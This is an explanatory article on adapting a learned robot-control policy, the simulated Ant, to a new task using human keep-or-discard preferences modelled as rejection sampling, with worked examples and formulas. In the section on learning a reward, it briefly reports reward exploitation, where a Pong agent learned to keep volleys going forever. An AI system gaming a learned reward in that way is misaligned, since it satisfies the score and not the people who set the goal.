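# Adapting a learned control policy to a new task with human preferences

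## What is being transferred, and what does the human do?

In reinforcement learning, task transfer means adapting a control policy learned for one task to a related task without training from scratch. One way to do this uses human preferences. People watch samples of the existing policy's behavior and pick the ones that suit the new task, and an algorithm retrains the policy on their choices.

In one example, a simulated robot called Ant, which has a torso and four legs, can already walk in any direction and must now walk in only one. Ant is a common test case in the field, and *Task Transfer by Preference-Based Cost Learning* (Jing, Ma and colleagues, 2018; conference paper 2019) uses this change as its hardest experiment. The *source task* is walking in any direction, and the *target task* is walking in the chosen direction.

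### States, actions, policies and trajectories

At every moment the robot is in some *state* and takes some *action*. The Farama Foundation's *Ant* page documents a newer version than the one Jing and colleagues adapted. In the newer version, the policy receives the state as 105 numbers: positions, joint angles, velocities and contact forces. An action is eight numbers between −1 and 1, one torque for each leg hinge, and the robot takes a new action every twentieth of a second.

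A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of each action *a* in each state *s*. A run of the policy produces a *trajectory* τ, the sequence of states and actions from the start of the run to its end; "behaviour" is the everyday word for it. Chance enters both the policy and the starting position, so the same policy produces different trajectories on different runs. The probability of any one of them is a product:

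$$p(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The last factor is the *dynamics*, the chance that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. For an Ant that walks anywhere, p(τ) spreads over all directions. The target task requires nearly all of that probability to be on one direction. Jing and colleagues transfer this distribution by starting with the one that the source policy gives and shifting it towards the one that the target task needs.

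A *reward* is a number that scores behaviour, and a *cost* is a reward with its sign reversed. Both add up over the steps of a trajectory. The standard Ant reward gives one point for each step on which the torso stays at a healthy height, adds the forward speed in metres per second, and subtracts half the squared size of the action and a small penalty for contact forces. If the Ant moves forward at one metre per second with each of its eight torques at 0.5, the squared torques add up to 2 and the action penalty is 1. Ignoring contact forces, the reward for that step is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The same gait in the opposite direction earns 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Over 1,000 steps the totals are about 1,000 and −1,000, although the two robots walk equally well. The source policy's learned balance and coordination therefore remain useful, and only the heading is wrong.

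### Which changes of task selection can handle

Tasks can differ in their states and actions, their dynamics, or their reward, a division that *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses. Selection here means that a *rater* (a person, or a program standing in for one) picks suitable trajectories from those the current policy produces. For selection, it helps to split differences in reward further, into changes in the goal and changes in how the task is carried out.

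A change of goal is the natural case. Besides the Ant, Jing and colleagues tested a car that could climb either of two peaks and then had to climb a specified one. They also tested Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that could go forward or backward and then had to go only backward. Each source policy already did the right thing some of the time. *Coverage* is how much probability the current policy gives to the behaviours that the target policy needs. It was lower in another test, where a robot arm that had learned to reach either of two targets had to reach the point midway between them. No cluster of the old runs matched the new goal, and Jing and colleagues found this transfer harder than the one with the car.

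A new task can keep the same goal and change only how the policy achieves it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught Half-Cheetah to move forward while standing on one leg. They started from an untrained policy, though. If a rater had instead selected among runs of an ordinary two-legged gait, a hop would probably have taken a long time to appear. A smoother or slower gait is a more promising request, since ordinary runs already vary in smoothness and speed.

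Changes in dynamics are harder to handle. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of two Half-Cheetahs governed by different physics, where the same action in the same state leads to different results. Raters' choices cannot alter the dynamics factor of p(τ). Selection can still help if the policy runs in the changed environment, because raters then judge what happens there. Recordings from the old environment, however, lose their value. Jing and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that the environment does not change.

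Selection alone cannot work when the robot's body changes. *Learning Invariant Feature Spaces to Transfer Skills with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the move from an arm with three links to an arm with four. Both arms do the same job, and the reward depends on the position of the hand in both, but their states and actions have different dimensions. The old policy has no command for the extra joint, so there is no behaviour to show a rater. Such cases require functions that map the states and actions of one task to those of the other, as *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes.

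### Why ask for preferences at all

The Ant's new goal is easy to write as a reward, by changing the direction in the speed term. Researchers like such tasks because, with a known reward, they can have a program answer the queries, as a *simulated rater*, and can measure the result exactly. Jing and colleagues used only simulated raters in their experiments.

Human preferences are useful when nobody can write a formula for the reward. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but doesn't give the person what they wanted.

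The usual alternative is demonstration, in which a person performs the task and an algorithm imitates it. To demonstrate a walk on the Ant directly, a person would have to set eight torques twenty times a second. Demonstration is even harder for swarms of robots. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag observe in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) that a person can hardly impersonate one robot of a swarm, and usually knows what the swarm should achieve but not what each robot should do. The same person can often tell which of two attempts is better. Even where demonstration is possible, Jing and colleagues object that demonstrations that match the target task exactly take a lot of effort to collect.

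*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) argues against asking people to score a robot's actions, say out of ten, because they cannot do so reliably. Christiano and colleagues likewise found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, and their hired raters took only three to five seconds per comparison on average. On the Ant task, training on human answers even produced a better walker than training on a simulated rater's answers, apparently because the people had been told to favour an upright posture. This was a single run with human raters, so it shows only that human judgement can add something to a written reward.

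### Three forms of judgement

Jing and colleagues use *keep or discard* feedback, in which raters see a batch of trajectories, keep those they prefer and discard the rest. Raters need some standard for this, and it may drift, so a clumsy walk that looks acceptable in the first round may look poor in the fifth.

A person comparing two runs doesn't need a standard for judging each one, but the comparison still produces a winner when both runs are bad. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli show an expert two short runs that begin in the same state, so that differences in outcome don't come from different starting points. This requires a simulator that can return to any chosen state. Christiano and colleagues removed that requirement by showing raters clips of one to two seconds that generally had different starting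 points. Raters could also call two clips equally good or impossible to compare, and pairs judged impossible to compare were left out of the data.

In *picking one of K*, the rater chooses from a set of K options instead of comparing two. K is called the *pool size*. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) describes such "choice queries" in online recommendation, where a user sees several items and selects one. Choosing one of eight walks can provide up to three bits of information, compared with one bit for a pair, but the rater has to watch all eight.

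### The Luce rule and the Bradley–Terry model

Raters make mistakes, and they make more of them when the options are close in quality. The standard description of this is the *Luce choice rule*. Given K trajectories with total rewards R(τ₁), …, R(τ_K), the rater picks trajectory τᵢ with probability

$$P(\tau_i) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{R(\tau_j)}}$$

With two options it becomes the *Bradley–Terry model*, the form that Christiano and colleagues fit to their comparisons:

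$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)} + e^{R(\tau_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2))}}$$

Suppose three walks have rewards 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of those rewards are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the rater picks the best walk with probability 0.67, the middle one with 0.24 and the worst with 0.09. If the rater sees only the first two, the probability of picking the better one is 0.73. The odds between those two walks are 2.72 to 1 in both cases, because under this rule a third option never changes the odds between the other two. This is a strong assumption, because one would expect a third walk that nearly copied the first to take choices mainly from the first, and the rule does not allow for that.

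Only differences in reward affect the rater's choices. Adding ten points to every walk would not change the probabilities, so choices alone cannot reveal the absolute level of a reward. The scale does matter, and *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) makes it explicit by multiplying the reward by a factor β. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring option approaches 1. At β = 3 the probability of 0.73 rises to 0.95. A separate parameter describes how well the rater knows the true reward, since a rater can choose consistently and still be wrong.

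Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one option is obviously better. This caps the probability of choosing the better option at 0.95, whereas in the plain model it approaches 1 as the gap in quality widens.

The Luce rule does not directly apply when a rater keeps or discards a single trajectory, because there is no other trajectory to compare it with. The counterpart in this case is an *acceptance probability*, the chance that a rater keeps the trajectory shown.

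### From ranking robots to transferring policies

Two papers at the same European machine-learning conference in 2011 proposed preference-based reinforcement learning in different forms. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011) used rankings of the actions available in a state, while Akrour and colleagues asked a person to rank whole behaviours. The robot demonstrates a candidate policy, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, and an algorithm fits a score to the rankings. The robot then generates new policies on its own, weighing the estimated score against novelty, and demonstrates the most promising one. Akrour and colleagues aimed to need only between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings, and tested the method on a robot in a maze and on a pair of robots that had to synchronise their movements. In *APRIL*, a year later, they chose the demonstrations more carefully and learned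 competent policies for two small benchmark problems from a couple of dozen rankings.

Wilson and colleagues, also in 2012, estimated the desired policy itself. Their algorithm maintains a probability distribution over possible target policies and updates it after each comparison. The expert in their tests was a program that knew a hand-designed target policy, so the results are little evidence of how people would cope with the queries.

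Christiano and colleagues extended the approach to real raters and larger problems in 2017. One neural network learned from the raters' comparisons to predict reward, while a second, the policy, trained on those predictions and produced new clips for the raters to compare. With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning trained on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks.

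All of these methods built a policy from scratch, whereas Jing and colleagues started from one that already worked on another task. They treated the rater's choices as rejection sampling, a statistical technique that turns samples from one distribution into samples from another by discarding some of them. They say that earlier preference methods had never studied the distribution of trajectories. This is slightly overstated, because the target policy that Wilson and colleagues infer determines such a distribution, though they did not use it to transfer a skill between tasks.

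### Three routes to the new task

There are three ways to make the Ant walk in one direction. The most direct is to *select behaviours and retrain*. Raters keep the walks that head the right way, an algorithm fits a new policy to them, and the new policy generates the next batch. The raters directly choose the training data, and progress depends on how well the batches cover the desired behaviour. The method of Jing and colleagues takes this approach, although it also extracts a cost function.

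A more ambitious approach is to *learn a reward and optimise it*, as Christiano and colleagues do. A learned reward also scores behaviours that nobody has judged, and can lead the policy to do things it has never done before. Their simulated one-legged Hopper learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. But optimisation can also exploit errors in the learned reward. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and its volleys went on indefinitely.

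Both routes need new judgements for every new task. *Reusing preferences from earlier tasks* is an attempt to avoid this. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns old human labels into *pseudo-labels*, preference labels for the target task that an algorithm produces, so that nobody has to judge the new behaviours. The goal, the dynamics and even the robot's body can differ between tasks, but the method assumes that people's preferences in related tasks have something in common, such as a liking for efficient movement. The Ant could well learn to walk smoothly from such labels, but it is harder to see how it could learn which direction to walk.

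## How can keeping and discarding behaviours turn one policy into another?

Jing and colleagues model the rater's choices as rejection sampling. The current policy supplies the trajectories, the rater discards some, and the rest should be distributed as if a policy for the target task had produced them. The method goes back to John von Neumann in 1951, and *Regenerative Rejection Sampling* (2026) counts it among the most common sampling algorithms.

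### Rejection sampling

*A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) introduces the method with a picture. The curve f(x) = 6x(1 − x) is a hump between 0 and 1 that fits exactly under the top of a rectangle of height 1.5. If we scatter points uniformly over the rectangle and discard those above the curve, more points remain where the curve is higher, so the horizontal positions of the remaining points are samples from f. The area under the curve is 1 and the area of the rectangle is 1.5, so two thirds of the points are kept.

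In this picture the starting distribution is uniform. With any other starting distribution g, some values already come up more often than others, and the chance of keeping a draw has to correct for that. The general recipe is to find a number M such that f(x) ≤ M·g(x) for every x, draw x from g, and keep it with probability f(x)/(M·g(x)). The chance that a single draw equals x and survives is then

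$$g(x)\cdot\frac{f(x)}{M\,g(x)} = \frac{f(x)}{M}$$

The starting distribution cancels, so the probability of drawing x and keeping it is f(x)/M. Adding this up over all x gives 1/M, the share of draws that are kept. Dividing f(x)/M by that share leaves f(x), so the kept draws follow f exactly.

### The hidden-cost model

For task transfer, g is the source policy's distribution of trajectories and f is the target policy's. Jing and colleagues assume that both have the form

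$$p(\tau) = \frac{e^{-C(\tau)}}{Z}$$

where C(τ) is the total cost of the trajectory on the task in question and Z is the sum of e^{−C} over all trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. One extra unit of cost makes a trajectory 2.72 times less likely. The form comes from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a cost from demonstrations. Many distributions have the same average cost as the demonstrations, and the method picks the most spread-out of them.

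Putting the two distributions into the recipe gives the acceptance probability:

$$p_{\text{keep}}(\tau) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(\tau)}{M\,p_{\text{source}}(\tau)} = \frac{Z_{\text{source}}}{M\,Z_{\text{target}}}\; e^{-\left(C_{\text{target}}(\tau) - C_{\text{source}}(\tau)\right)}$$

The difference in the exponent is the *hidden cost*, C_h(τ) = C_target(τ) − C_source(τ). Jing and colleagues assume that raters act on this cost but don't state it as a number.

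With the smallest M that works, the constant in front simplifies, so the rater doesn't need to know M or either Z. The rater always keeps the trajectory with the lowest hidden cost, and keeps any other with probability e^{−d}, where d is the amount by which its hidden cost exceeds that minimum. The rater keeps a trajectory with d = 1 about 37% of the time, and one with d = 3 about 5% of the time. The excess has to be measured from the minimum because a negative d would make e^{−d} greater than 1, which cannot be a probability. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) makes a matching assumption in a similar derivation, that the reward is never positive.

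Multiplying the source distribution by the acceptance probability gives p_target(τ)/M, so the source cost cancels, just as g did. Dividing this by the fraction of behaviours kept shows that the kept set follows the target distribution. If every assumption holds, one round of keeping and discarding is enough.

### An example with three gaits

Suppose the Ant has only three behaviours: a fast, a medium and a slow walk. The source policy produces them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The target task calls for a little more caution, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The ratio of target to source probability is largest for the slow walk, at 0.2/0.1 = 2, so M = 2.

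| Gait | Source | Target | Target ÷ source | Chance of keeping | Kept out of 1,000 runs | Share of kept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.417 | 250 | 50% |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 150 | 30% |
| Slow | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 100 | 20% |

The rater keeps 500 of the 1,000 runs, and the kept runs match the target policy's proportions of each gait. The probability of keeping a run depends on how far the source policy over- or underproduces its gait relative to the target. The rater discards fast walks most often, even though they are the most common gait under the target policy, because the source produces too many of them. It never discards slow walks, the rarest gait under the target, because the source produces too few.

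An M larger than necessary wastes samples but doesn't change the result. With M = 10, the acceptance probabilities fall to 0.083, 0.1 and 0.2, and the rater keeps only 100 runs, in the same proportions. If M is too small, the proportions come out wrong. With M = 1, the slow walk would need an acceptance probability of 2, but the rater can at most keep every slow walk, so the kept set comes out at 56%, 33% and 11%.

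### What the source policy must already do

Raters can only keep behaviours that the source policy produces. If it never walked slowly, the kept set would contain no slow walks, whatever the acceptance probabilities were. Jing and colleagues therefore require the source policy to give nonzero probability to every trajectory that has nonzero probability under the target policy. Statisticians call this the *support condition*.

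The ratio of target to source must also stay below some finite M. For example, walking speed might vary around one metre per second in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.1 under the source policy and 0.2 under the target. Both policies can produce any speed, but the ratio is already almost 6,000 at half a metre per second from the average. It grows without limit further out, so no M exists. If the two policies swap roles, the ratio is highest at the average speed, where it equals 2. A source policy that varies more than the target is therefore much easier to select from than one that varies less.

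When no M exists, exact sampling is generally impossible, and Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, studied how close one can get. They pick a cut-off, ignore the trajectories whose ratio exceeds it, and perform ordinary rejection sampling on the rest. The error is then at most about the target policy's probability of producing an ignored trajectory. The number of samples needed depends on how one measures the distance between the distributions. If one knows only the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio under the target, a sufficient number of samples grows exponentially with the divergence divided by the permitted error. Block and Polyanskiy also prove that no selection rule can do much better here than von Neumann's method.

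### How many samples one kept trajectory costs

The rater keeps each run with probability 1/M, so they see M runs on average for each one they keep. Jing and colleagues describe M as the expected number of rejections before an acceptance, but that number is M − 1. With M = 2, for example, the rater rejects one run on average before keeping one.

The number of runs needed to keep one varies a good deal around its average. *Rejection sampling from shape-constrained distributions in sublinear time* (2021) notes that it follows a geometric distribution, like the number of coin tosses needed to get a head. Block and Polyanskiy show that the chance of keeping none of n runs is at most e^{−n/M}. With M = 100, a rater who watches 100 runs still has about a 37% chance of keeping none, and needs to watch about 300 to reduce that chance to 5%.

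M grows quickly when the source policy rarely does what the target needs. Suppose the Ant walks slowly in 1% of its runs instead of 10%, with 66% fast and 33% medium, while the target stays the same. The ratio for the slow walk rises to 20. Out of 1,000 runs, the rater must now keep all 10 slow walks, 15 of the 330 medium ones and 25 of the 660 fast ones. The rater must discard the other 635 fast walks only because there are so few slow ones, not because anything is wrong with them. A person probably wouldn't do this without seeing a reason on the screen.

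Jing and colleagues' algorithm doesn't allow such severe selection. They found in early experiments that training was more stable if the rater discarded no more than half of each batch, and they built in that limit. Keeping at least half of the runs can at most double the share of any behaviour. The Ant's slow walks could go from 1% to 2% in one round, and would need at least five rounds to reach 20%, even if the policy reproduced each kept set perfectly. Exact transfer in a single round is therefore possible only where M is 2 or less. For larger M, the algorithm relies on repeated rounds.

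### Why the dynamics must stay the same

If the environment is the same for source and target, the starting-state and dynamics factors of p(τ) appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio and cancel. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, write the result for any two policies in one environment:

$$\frac{p_{\text{target}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{source}}(\tau)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{source}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

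The remaining factors compare only the actions each policy would choose. If the floor became slippery between the two tasks, the dynamics factors would no longer cancel. Some trajectories on the new floor might never occur on the old one, in which case the support condition would fail.

The product also shows how M can become very large for long runs. If the target policy makes some action 1% more likely than the source does at every step, the ratios multiply to 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, over 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues studied the same ratio as a weight for estimating one policy's reward from another's runs, and note that its variance can grow exponentially with the length of the run. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* has the equivalent result for rejection sampling. If M bounds the ratio for one coordinate, the ratio for d independent coordinates is only guaranteed to be at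 most M^d.

M can stay small even in a long run. Suppose the source Ant picks one of eight headings at random when it starts and then keeps to it, while the target policy always picks the same heading and otherwise walks identically. The policies differ in only one decision, so M is 8 however long the Ant walks. A change that affects every step, such as a different way of placing the feet, makes M grow rapidly with the length of the run.

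### Lucky runs

Because the dynamics cancel in the ratio, an exact rater gives no credit for luck. If a robot makes a reckless leap and happens to land well, the rater considers only how likely the target policy would be to attempt the leap compared with the source policy. A person watching the recording will more naturally judge the outcome.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) shows that a policy trained on good outcomes can learn to gamble even when a safe action guarantees the same reward. In its toy task, one action always earns a reward of 1, while two others are gambles. A third of the runs that earned 1 did so by gambling, so a policy that copied those runs would gamble a third of the time.

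Being stricter doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) simulates a choice among 100 options, 99 of which pay 0.5 on average but usually pay close to 0 or close to 1. Keeping only results above a threshold improved the average payoff at moderate to fairly high thresholds. At higher thresholds, selection began to favour volatile options with poor averages, because they occasionally produced very high results.

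The exponential form of the model has a related weakness when the environment is random. If trajectories followed e^{−C}/Z, with a cost that depends only on states and actions, good outcomes would be more frequent than the true dynamics allow. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes this as an agent assuming it can partly influence the dynamics, and corrects it by fixing the dynamics at their true values and letting only the policy change. The problem hardly arises in the Ant simulator, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, but it would on a physical robot.

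### Can a person be this rater?

The acceptance probability divides by p_source(τ), so the rater has to know how often the current policy produces the behaviour being judged. If the source policy instead produced the same three gaits with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and the target stayed the same, the chance of keeping a fast walk should be 0.83 instead of 0.42, and the chance of keeping a medium walk 0.25 instead of 0.5. The recordings could be identical in both cases, so a person who judges one recording at a time cannot tell which source policy it came from.

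Seeing the whole batch helps a little. A rater who notices that 60 of 100 walks are fast could discard some of them to reduce their share. But the rater would also need to have the target percentages in mind, and real trajectories don't fall into three distinct, countable types.

The experiments of Jing and colleagues don't test this assumption, because their simulated rater calculated the hidden cost from the known costs of the source and target tasks. Even then, the calculation matches the formula only if the source policy's trajectories follow e^{−C}/Z for the source cost. That policy was trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains for high reward, and there is no reason to expect its trajectories to follow exactly that distribution.

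There is evidence that people rate the same action differently depending on the learner's earlier behaviour. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. Depending on the group, the dog at first walked straight through the forbidden cells, took a safe detour, or took the best route. In the last episode every dog took the detour, and participants rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. The first step of the detour received an average of +9.8 if the dog had previously walked through the forbidden cells, −18.3 if it had always taken the detour, and −10.8 if it had previously taken the best route.

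So the same action earned praise or blame depending on what came before. The participants weren't rewarding rarity, because the detour was equally new for both dogs and only participants whose dog had been bad approved of it. MacGlashan and colleagues explain this by the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than what the policy usually does in that state. The participants rated single steps, so the result applies only indirectly to keeping and discarding whole runs. Still, it is evidence against the density ratio as a description of how people judge behaviour, and against the simpler idea that a rater's standards stay fixed.

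### What one round with a fixed taste produces

That simpler idea is nevertheless useful for working out what one round does. Suppose the rater keeps each trajectory with a probability that depends only on the trajectory. The kept set is then the source distribution multiplied by that probability and rescaled. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the same form for language models, where the best policy under a reward r and a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀ is

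$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

with β setting the strength of the penalty. The original distribution stays in the result as a factor. In the scheme of Jing and colleagues it cancels, because their rater divides by it.

In the three-gait example, a rater who judges only by the target cost keeps walks in proportion to their target probabilities, which means all of the fast walks, 60% of the medium ones and 40% of the slow ones. The original source policy produces 60% fast, 30% medium and 10% slow walks, so the kept set is 73% fast, 22% medium and 5% slow. The target needs twice the source's share of slow walks, but selection halves that share. With the other source policy, which produces 30%, 60% and 10%, the same rater ends up with 43%, 51% and 6%. The rater knows which behaviours have a low cost on the target task, but one round of selection with fixed preferences cannot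 produce a mixture chosen in advance.

The model can fit any rater who keeps every trajectory with some positive probability, provided we define the target as the distribution that the first round of selection produces. Such a rater acts as if each trajectory had a hidden cost equal to minus the logarithm of the probability of keeping it, and rejection sampling is exact by definition. However, this target depends on the source policy, and a second round with the same preferences will shift the distribution again, so the definition gives no fixed end point for repeated selection.

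The difficulty doesn't arise when a behaviour either meets the goal or fails it. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word. Discarding every text that contains one leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. The same holds for an Ant that must walk in one direction. If 10% of the source policy's runs go the right way and the rater keeps all of those and no others, M is 10, and the kept runs have exactly the source policy's distribution of walks in that direction. The rater doesn't need to know how common each walk is. The kept runs also have the same faults as before, so if the source Ant limps when it heads that way, the selected Ant limps just as often unless the rater also discards limping runs.

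## How is a working policy rebuilt from the behaviours that were kept?

The Ant needs a policy that gives an action in every state. Each recording gives only the actions from one run, and on its next run the Ant will soon reach a state that no recording contains. A policy is also needed to produce new walks for raters to judge. Jing and colleagues therefore retrain the policy between rounds of selection, aiming for trajectories with the same distribution as the kept ones.

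The simplest way to rebuild a policy from the kept runs is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. The policy shouldn't match the recordings exactly, though. In a large environment, most state-action pairs never appear in a finite sample, and *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) notes that a policy matching the sample exactly would have to avoid all of them. The algorithm therefore has to generalise from the kept runs, which Jing and colleagues do by learning a cost function together with the policy.

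### Learning a cost from the recordings

Their starting point is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the source of the form e^{−C}/Z in the hidden-cost model. It looks for the cost function that makes the kept trajectories as probable as possible. If the cost has adjustable parameters θ and B is the kept set, the quantity to minimise is the average of −log p(τ) over B:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\in B}\left[C_\theta(\tau)\right] + \log Z_\theta$$

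Giving every trajectory a low cost would reduce the first term, but it would also increase Z, so the kept trajectories must become cheap relative to the others. The gradient shows how this happens:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\in B}\left[\nabla_\theta C_\theta(\tau)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta C_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

Suppose the cost is a weight *w* times the walking speed. The gradient is the average speed of the kept walks minus the average speed of the walks that the current cost makes likely. If those averages are 0.6 and 1.0 metres per second, the gradient is −0.4, so training increases *w*, which raises the cost of fast walking. Learning stops when the two averages are equal.

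The average over p_θ is hard to compute because it covers every trajectory the Ant could produce. Jing and colleagues describe the usual methods of computing it as slow and numerically unstable. The adversarial version instead trains a policy to generate those trajectories.

### A policy and a discriminator

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The *generator* produces samples, and the *discriminator* estimates the probability that a sample came from the data rather than the generator. In task transfer, the policy is the generator and the kept trajectories are the data.

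*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) shows that one way of doing maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is mathematically equivalent to a GAN whose discriminator receives the generator's probability for each sample. The discriminator then has the form

$$D(\tau) = \frac{\frac{1}{Z}e^{-C(\tau)}}{\frac{1}{Z}e^{-C(\tau)} + G(\tau)}$$

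where G(τ) is the probability that the policy produces τ. If the learned cost makes a trajectory three times as probable as the policy does, D is 0.75. If the two probabilities agree, D is 0.5. Since G is already known, the discriminator only has to learn the cost.

Whole trajectories turn out to be poor training examples. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a discriminator trained on them easily overfits, and the method was ineffective on all but the simplest of four benchmark tasks. It also doesn't give a separate cost for each step, which is what ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms use. Jing and colleagues therefore apply the formula to single pairs of state and action:

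$$D(s,a) = \frac{\frac{1}{Z}e^{-c(s,a)}}{\frac{1}{Z}e^{-c(s,a)} + G(s,a)}$$

The cost follows in two steps. Dividing 1 − D by D removes the common denominator and leaves

$$\frac{1-D(s,a)}{D(s,a)} = G(s,a)\, Z\, e^{c(s,a)}$$

Taking logarithms and moving log G to the other side gives the cost estimate:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \log Z = \log\left(1-D(s,a)\right) - \log D(s,a) - \log G(s,a)$$

Suppose the policy takes an action with probability 0.2 in some state, and D is 0.75. The estimated cost is log 0.25 − log 0.75 − log 0.2, or about 0.51. Since e^{−0.51} is 0.6, this means that the action should have a probability of 0.6, three times its current value. (The calculation assumes that the policy visits this state as often as the kept runs do. If it doesn't, the estimate also contains the ratio of the two visiting frequencies.)

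Jing and colleagues argue that the unknown log Z doesn't matter, because adding a constant to the cost doesn't change which policy is best. This is true if all runs have the same number of steps. If a run ends when the Ant falls over, a positive constant at each step adds more to the total cost of longer runs, so a policy that falls early could score better.

### An entropy term with the wrong sign

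The policy then trains against the discriminator. Jing and colleagues give its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\log(1-D) - \log D\right] + \mathcal{H}(\pi), \qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

where 𝓗 is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its actions are. Because G is the policy, the entropy term equals the average of −log G, and the whole loss equals the average of the estimated cost. Minimising it favours the cheapest action over a mixture.

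Suppose the kept runs contain one action 60% of the time in a given state and another 40% of the time, with estimated costs of 0.51 and 0.92. A policy that minimises average cost always takes the 60% action. With the entropy term, the loss is smallest when the policy reproduces the intended 60/40 mixture. Fu and colleagues use that version, as do Jing and colleagues in their theorem about the generator. The printed loss therefore conflicts with the aim of copying a distribution.

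Jing and colleagues' experiments could not have revealed the conflict. They checked whether a rebuilt policy had recovered the distribution of its demonstrations by comparing its average cost with the expert's. A policy that always took the most common good action could pass that test even if its behaviour varied far less than the demonstrations.

### How GAIL and AIRL differ

Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, also trains a policy against a discriminator, but the discriminator has no special form and does not receive the policy's probabilities. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) gives the problem that GAIL solves:

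$$\min_\pi\; D_{JS}(\rho_\pi, \rho_{\pi_E}) - \lambda \mathcal{H}(\pi)$$

Here ρ is the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two distributions. GAIL subtracts entropy from the loss it minimises, which encourages variety. Jing and colleagues describe their loss as similar to GAIL's with an extra entropy penalty, which instead discourages variety.

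When GAIL succeeds, its discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action, so no cost can be extracted from it. The method of Jing and colleagues still yields a cost at that point because of the −log G term. With D at 0.5 the other two terms cancel, and the estimate becomes

$$\tilde c(s,a) = -\log G(s,a)$$

The learned cost is the negative logarithm of the policy's own action probability. Once training has converged, it contains no information that isn't already in the policy.

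Fu and colleagues had published the same state–action discriminator in 2017, with a learned reward *f* in place of −c̃. They identified the final *f* as the advantage, the quantity that MacGlashan and colleagues used to explain people's feedback. Such a reward is enough for imitation, but for cases where the environment changes, they developed a restricted form, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which is meant to separate the goal from the environment.

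### The algorithm step by step

Jing and colleagues combine selection and retraining in a loop. It starts from a set of source-task recordings, B₀, together with a stopping threshold ε and a limit on the number of rounds. Each round has five steps:

1. For N training steps, the current policy generates a trajectory, the discriminator learns to distinguish it from those in the previous kept set, and the policy updates to reduce its loss.
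2. The retrained policy produces a new batch.
3. Raters divide the batch into kept and discarded trajectories, discarding no more than half.
4. The algorithm picks a fraction β of the discarded trajectories at random and returns them to the kept set.
5. The loop ends if the ratio of discarded to kept trajectories is below ε, or if it has reached the round limit.

The output is the current policy. Each round starts with the previous round's networks. Jing and colleagues found this faster than starting afresh, with the same results.

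The raters don't influence the first training phase, where the algorithm only learns to imitate the source policy. Their last selection has no effect either, because the loop ends before the policy trains on it. With a limit of six rounds, five selections influence the result. The unused selection hardly matters if the loop ends because raters discarded almost nothing, but if the loop ends at the round limit, one more training phase would put that selection to use.

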